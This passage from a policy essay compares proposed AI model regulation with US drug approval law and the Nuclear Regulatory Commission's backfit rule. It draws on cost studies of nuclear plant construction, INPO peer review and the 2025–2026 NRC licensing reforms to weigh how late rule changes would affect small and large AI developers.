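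The incentives probably explain some of the increase, but genetics also advanced enormously. The legal standard stayed the same, though the FDA often accepts smaller trials for rare diseases because there are few patients to recruit. Growth in rare-disease drugs may partly explain why fewer approvals are now based on two main trials.

### How small companies returned

Small companies now play a much larger part in drug development than Thomas's results might suggest. *No contest small pharma innovates better than big pharma*, from the US think tank FREOPP, describes an industry that increasingly relies on emerging companies with small research budgets.

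Many of these companies develop a drug through early trials, then license it to a large company that can pay for the final trials and has staff who know how to apply for approval. The small company usually receives a payment at the start, more if the drug passes certain stages, and a share of sales. In 2020, for example, the German company BioNTech had no approved product when it designed a Covid-19 vaccine. Pfizer ran the main trial, and the two companies shared the profits.

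Licensing lets small companies keep inventing, but it does less for competition among sellers. If ten small companies license their drugs to the same three large ones, patients have more treatments but may still depend on three suppliers. Licensing also gives the large companies bargaining power, because a small company that cannot afford the final trials has to accept one of their offers or find new investors.

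### What carries over to AI models

The tests governments have proposed for AI resemble the 1938 safety requirement more than the 1962 amendments. A developer would have to show that its model is safe enough, but not that it is useful. Peltzman's estimate of the cost of proving effectiveness therefore doesn't apply directly to AI.

His argument that customers learn from experience is also weaker for AI. Unlike a patient whose drug doesn't work, an attacker whose model is good at breaking into hospitals has no reason to stop using it. The people harmed are not the model's customers, so its developer has less commercial reason to fix the problem.

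Thomas's findings are more relevant, because the cost of testing an AI model may also be largely fixed. The EU's privacy law likewise hurt small firms more than large ones, at least at first. But AI rules can use a threshold to exempt small developers, while the 1962 amendments applied to every drug manufacturer.

Stern's results would apply differently at the frontier. The first developer to reach a new level of capability is usually one of the largest, so it is best able to wait while a regulator works out how to test the model. A smaller developer that reaches that level six months later would benefit from the settled requirements if the regulator publishes them. Under the White House framework, the smaller developer might face the same uncertainty as the first because the text is secret.

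General-purpose models also have far more uses than drugs. Regulators approve a drug for a particular disease, and the company needs more evidence before it can advertise the drug for another. If AI models needed separate approval for each use, a start-up that uses one to read medical invoices might need its own approval even though it had not changed the model's dangerous abilities. A regulator could avoid this by testing the underlying model for a short list of dangers and leaving specific uses to the rules for each industry.

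Updates are another difficulty. A developer may change a model every month, and if each version needed a 30-day review, it would almost always have one under review. A 2022 US law addresses this problem for medical devices by letting companies get advance approval for specified future changes. An AI developer and a regulator could similarly agree in advance on which updates need a full review and which need only some tests repeated.

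The FDA also tried assessing companies instead of individual products. In 2017 it chose nine participants for a pilot programme on health software, including Apple, Samsung and Johnson & Johnson. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* noted that the selection included some smaller organisations but favoured large corporations. In a 2022 report, the FDA concluded that a new approach to such software would require legislation. Approving companies would suit products that change often, but a new developer has no track record to support its approval.

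Because developers can update closed models, a regulator could accept less testing before release in return for close monitoring afterwards. This would lower the cost of entry for a small developer, but it would be risky for open-weight models, which developers can't recall.

A small AI lab could also follow the drug industry and license its model to a larger company that pays for testing and security. A patent usually protects a new drug while its inventor negotiates, but an AI lab's advantage may be a training method that is hard to patent and that a larger company could copy after learning how it works. The lab might therefore have to sell itself outright, which would leave customers with one fewer independent developer.

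## Nuclear power and the cost of changing rules

In the 1970s, US power companies often received new safety requirements for nuclear plants they had already partly built. The changes made many plants safer, but they added to construction costs that were rising for other reasons. Under its backfit rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now has to justify most new requirements for a plant it has already licensed, though it can still make urgent changes.

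### New requirements during construction

Reviews of nuclear plants had already become longer by 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* quotes the AEC's explanation: new environmental laws, more public hearings, and the 1971 Calvert Cliffs court ruling, which made the AEC examine each plant's environmental effects more thoroughly.

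In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables that operators needed to control safety equipment. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded to the second accident with about 180 requirements and gave companies no guidance on which mattered most, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984). The NRC often changed requirements through bulletins, guides and informal meetings. One utility expected the changes after Three Mile Island to cost $74 million at a single plant.

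Utilities cancelled 100 reactor orders between 1972 and 1982 (Rothwell, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*, 1992). Many of these cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident, when demand for electricity was already growing more slowly than utilities had expected.

### How a late change multiplies the cost

Suppose the NRC decides that a plant's main and backup cables must run through separate rooms, after workers have installed them side by side. Engineers redraw the plans and order more cable. Workers remove the old cables, cut new openings and fit new supports, while other crews wait to work in the rooms. Inspectors then check everything again.

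*The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of the same 1984 report, shows how much more cable and labour plants came to need. A typical 1971 design used about 2,000 feet of cable per megawatt, while plants due for completion in 1982–85 averaged about 5,000. Construction labour rose from 3.5 hours per kilowatt for a plant begun in 1967 to 21.6 hours for the later group. Some of the increase came from rework to meet stricter quality-control requirements.

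Delay adds interest, because the company borrows money years before it can sell electricity. Economists call a plant's cost without interest its overnight cost, as if workers had built it in one night. The table applies one of the chapter's scenarios to a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion. The scenario has 12% interest, 7% general inflation, and a 9% annual rise in the cost of nuclear labour and parts. The results exclude general inflation.

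| | Finished in 8 years | Finished in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the design | $1.30 billion | $1.48 billion |
| Rework adds 20% to the overnight cost | $1.56 billion | $1.78 billion |

A change that adds $200 million of work and four years of delay therefore raises the final cost by about $480 million. A delay of that length was realistic, since plants with construction permits from 1966 to 1971 generally took 60 to 80 months to build, while those with permits from 1971 to 1974 averaged 120 months.

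### How much of the increase came from regulation?

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined the costs of 107 US plants. The cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the industry's total capacity doubled. Repeating a design didn't lower costs, and for three of the four most widely built designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

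For one common reactor design, 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. This was partly due to regulation, since engineers had to revise plans and document their work for inspectors, and partly due to poor management. Construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of problems such as missing tools, crowded work areas and clashing crew schedules.

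The researchers estimated regulation's share of the cost increase only for the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping. Safety inspections and procedures that interfered with work on site accounted for about 30% of the increase in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017. Another 30% came from research and development, including a new design with a much thicker steel shell, and the remaining 40% or so came from worsening performance on site. These shares may not apply to whole plants, because the building's direct cost was only 3–4% of the total. Regulation's share for the building could also be higher than 30%, because the new design was partly meant to improve safety.

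*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs rose rapidly in the US but much more slowly in many other countries, and in some countries and periods they fell, which suggests that steep increases were not inevitable. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus wrote that costs rose sharply for US plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, about a third of the country's fleet. This fits the idea that late rule changes caused much of the increase.

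Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accused the original researchers of selecting favourable data and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also objected that overnight costs leave out interest. This matters here because interest is a large part of the cost of a delay. Eash-Gates and colleagues added that independently verified figures are mostly missing for Japan and South Korea, two of the countries with milder cost increases.

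Economists and government analysts had disagreed about the cause much earlier. Montgomery and Quirk of the California Institute of Technology argued in *Cost escalation in nuclear power* that licensing changes, including environmental reviews and stricter safety standards, were the main cause of the cost increase after 1970. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that regulation was not the main source of delay. It blamed utilities for postponing plants when demand slowed, scaling up reactors too quickly and starting construction with incomplete designs.

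The differences in cost between utilities are strong evidence that management mattered. Among plants due for completion in the mid-1980s, Long Island Lighting's Shoreham cost about $3,500 per kilowatt and Duke Power's McGuire $840, although the NRC regulated both companies. Local wages explain some of the gap. But two nearly identical reactors in Florida suggest that management was not the only cause of high costs. St. Lucie 2, finished in 1983, cost about 50% more than St. Lucie 1, finished in 1976, even though their owner had improved its construction management in the meantime.

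Regulation probably caused a substantial part of the cost increase, but there seems to be no reliable estimate of its share for whole plants. The causes also made each other worse, because a company that started building with half-finished drawings had more to tear out when a requirement changed. A plant cost 8–10% less for each site its owner had previously built, so the same changing rules were probably hardest on newcomers.

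### The backfit rule

An earlier backfit rule left decisions largely to the NRC's discretion, and by 1984 the agency had never formally used it. The NRC adopted a stricter version in 1985. Two years later, a federal appeals court struck down that version because it did not clearly prevent the agency from considering costs when deciding what basic safety required. The NRC corrected the rule in 1988 and has amended it only three times since.

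Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting*, the NRC has to answer up to five questions:

1. Is the change a backfit? It is if a new requirement, or a new staff interpretation of an old one, makes a company alter an approved plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation.
2. Does the plant need the change to comply with its licence, existing rules or the company's written commitments? If so, the NRC can order it without comparing costs and benefits.
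3. Does the public need the change for adequate protection? If so, the NRC must order it whatever it costs. The agency can also redefine what level of protection is adequate.
4. If neither exception applies, would the change substantially increase overall protection? A small improvement is not enough, even if it is cheap.
5. Does the extra protection justify the direct and indirect costs at that plant? The NRC can consider lost production, workers' exposure to radiation, added complexity and the plant's age.

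Suppose a $50 million pump would halve a plant's yearly chance of a severe accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. If the accident would cause $200 billion in damage, the pump prevents an average of $1 million in damage a year, or $20 million over 20 years, so it fails the cost comparison. If the original chance were 1 in 10,000, the pump would prevent an average of $200 million in damage over the same period and pass. If the NRC found that the plant lacked adequate protection without the pump, the company would have to install it in either case.

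In an emergency, the NRC can order a change immediately and document its reasons afterwards, so it can act as quickly as the government did with its emergency pipeline directives. If several methods would meet the requirement, the company can normally choose which one to use.

Because the rule covers new interpretations, officials can't avoid the test by changing their reading of an old regulation. This addresses one of the industry's main complaints from the 1970s. NRC guidance describes the rule's purpose as "discipline, predictability, and optimal use" of resources.

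The rule also makes requirements less equal, because an old plant can keep equipment that the NRC would not accept in a new one. This favours established operators, although building an improvement into a new plant usually costs much less than adding it to an old one.

### Does the rule block safety improvements?

The rule both allowed and blocked changes after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. A year later, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare portable equipment for a long loss of power. The agency considered this equipment necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs.

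In 2012 NRC staff also recommended filters for 31 US reactors with designs similar to those at Fukushima. The filters would trap radioactive material if operators had to release gas during a meltdown, and would cost roughly $15 million per reactor. The staff calculated that the measurable benefits did not justify the cost, but argued that the filters were worth requiring because of other benefits that were hard to measure. The commissioners declined to require filters in 2013 and dropped the idea in 2015, although several European countries already used such filters.

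Critics can fairly cite the filters as a safety improvement that the backfit test helped to stop. Whether the decision was wrong depends on estimates of very rare accidents. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1984 that existing methods could not fully measure safety gains and that a cost-benefit test alone would probably be unworkable. When the regulator must prove that a change is worthwhile, uncertainty tends to favour leaving the plant as it is.

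Changing a plant can also create dangers. In 1980, workers at Crystal River in Florida set off a series of unplanned events when they tried to install a monitor while the reactor was running. The reactor then shut down safely. Extra pipe supports meant to protect against earthquakes can strain pipes in normal use. But one study found that the changes after Three Mile Island may have made a large accident up to six times less likely at some plants. A strict test could have delayed some of those changes along with the less useful ones.

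### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. An accident at one plant could bring new requirements for every plant and turn the public against the whole industry. The Office of Technology Assessment described all reactors as "hostage, in a sense, to the poorest performing units".

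INPO inspects plants using teams that include staff from other companies with similar plants. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *40 Years After Three Mile Island*, every company that operates a power reactor takes part. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, which makes it easier for companies to admit problems, but the industry's mutual insurer uses them to help set premiums. A bad rating can therefore cost a company money as well as embarrass its executives in front of their peers.

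US plants became more reliable over the same period. Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by 2000. But INPO was only one of several influences. The NRC had also stationed its own inspectors at plants and imposed many new requirements, and companies earned more when their reactors ran without interruption. The Nuclear Energy Institute credits the industry's own efforts for its safety record, but it is the industry's trade association.

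Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania is a better test of what INPO could do alone. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. In this case peer pressure worked only after a regulator had closed the plant. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, a problem that both the NRC and INPO had missed.

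AI developers have less reason to police each other than nuclear utilities did in 1979. Most utilities could share lessons without losing customers, but frontier developers compete directly. The June 2026 order removed only Anthropic's models, which gave its rivals a chance to win customers. Developers would depend more on each other's safety if they expected an accident at one company to bring restrictions for all of them.

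### Licensing reforms for small developers

A small company with a new reactor design has to pay for a long review before it earns anything, and the NRC charges by the hour. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. His order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), also sets an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor. It calls for caps on hourly fees, standardised applications for very small reactors, and "stringent thresholds" for when the agency can demand design changes after construction has begun.

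By March 2026 the NRC had planned or published 21 proposed rules, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists a proposed rule for microreactors, which are small enough to build in a factory.

On 22 October the NRC finished the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. Developers can now support an application with results from reactors they tested with the Energy or War Department (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). A small company may avoid paying for the same tests twice, but it still has to show that its commercial reactor meets NRC requirements. Eight days later the agency finished a rule meant to resolve most contested licensing hearings in about a year, and the simplest in about six months.

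The largest proposal is a 553-page package from July. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that the NRC could no longer order changes to a certified design merely to make plants more alike. A licence to manufacture reactors in a factory could last 40 years instead of 15, although no company has obtained one yet. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commissioners to review the final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, after the president's November deadline.

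Predictable deadlines should help small developers most. However, the order also directed the NRC to cut staff and limit the work of its independent safety committee. In November, the agency narrowed the committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). If hurried reviewers miss a design fault, the company may discover it during construction, when it costs most to fix. It is too early to know whether the reforms will bring in more companies or make accidents more likely.

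### A backfit test for AI models

The backfit rule protects investments that companies expect to use for decades. The table compares a reactor with a model that its developer replaces after six months.

| | Reactor | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Useful life | 40 years or more | About six months |
| Share of that life lost to a 30-day delay | 0.2% | 16% |
| Typical late change | New pipes, cables or concrete | A new classifier or more training |
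| Evidence about accidents | Decades of operating records | Short records and disputed tests |

If a regulator needed a year to analyse a new requirement, the AI model it was meant for would be obsolete before the analysis was finished. A nuclear-style test would then exempt every model from all but urgent changes. The regulator could instead apply the requirement to the next model, with a few months' notice. That would not work for reactors, because existing plants might run for decades without the improvement.

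Late changes can still be expensive for AI developers. If a regulator banned some of the training data halfway through a $140 million run, the developer could lose $70 million of work. The regulator could avoid this by not changing the requirements that affect training once a run has begun. It could change the requirements for other safeguards more freely, since some can be replaced quickly. Anthropic, for example, trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks.

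A backfit test makes more sense for the parts of an AI company that outlast any one model, such as its secure data centres, monitoring systems and safety procedures. Customers such as the hospital in the earlier adoption example also make longer-term investments, so a regulator should include the cost of interrupting their access when it compares costs and benefits.

The nuclear rule also depends on a basic level of protection that companies must provide regardless of cost. AI has no agreed equivalent. Without one, a regulator could avoid the cost test by calling every change essential, or a developer could block a useful change by demanding proof that nobody can provide. Congress or the regulator would first have to set a minimum standard, such as how well a developer must protect its models against theft.

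An exception for urgent dangers would still let the government act within a day, as it did in June. But under a rule like the NRC's, the Commerce Department would have had to document the order's purpose and why it was necessary.
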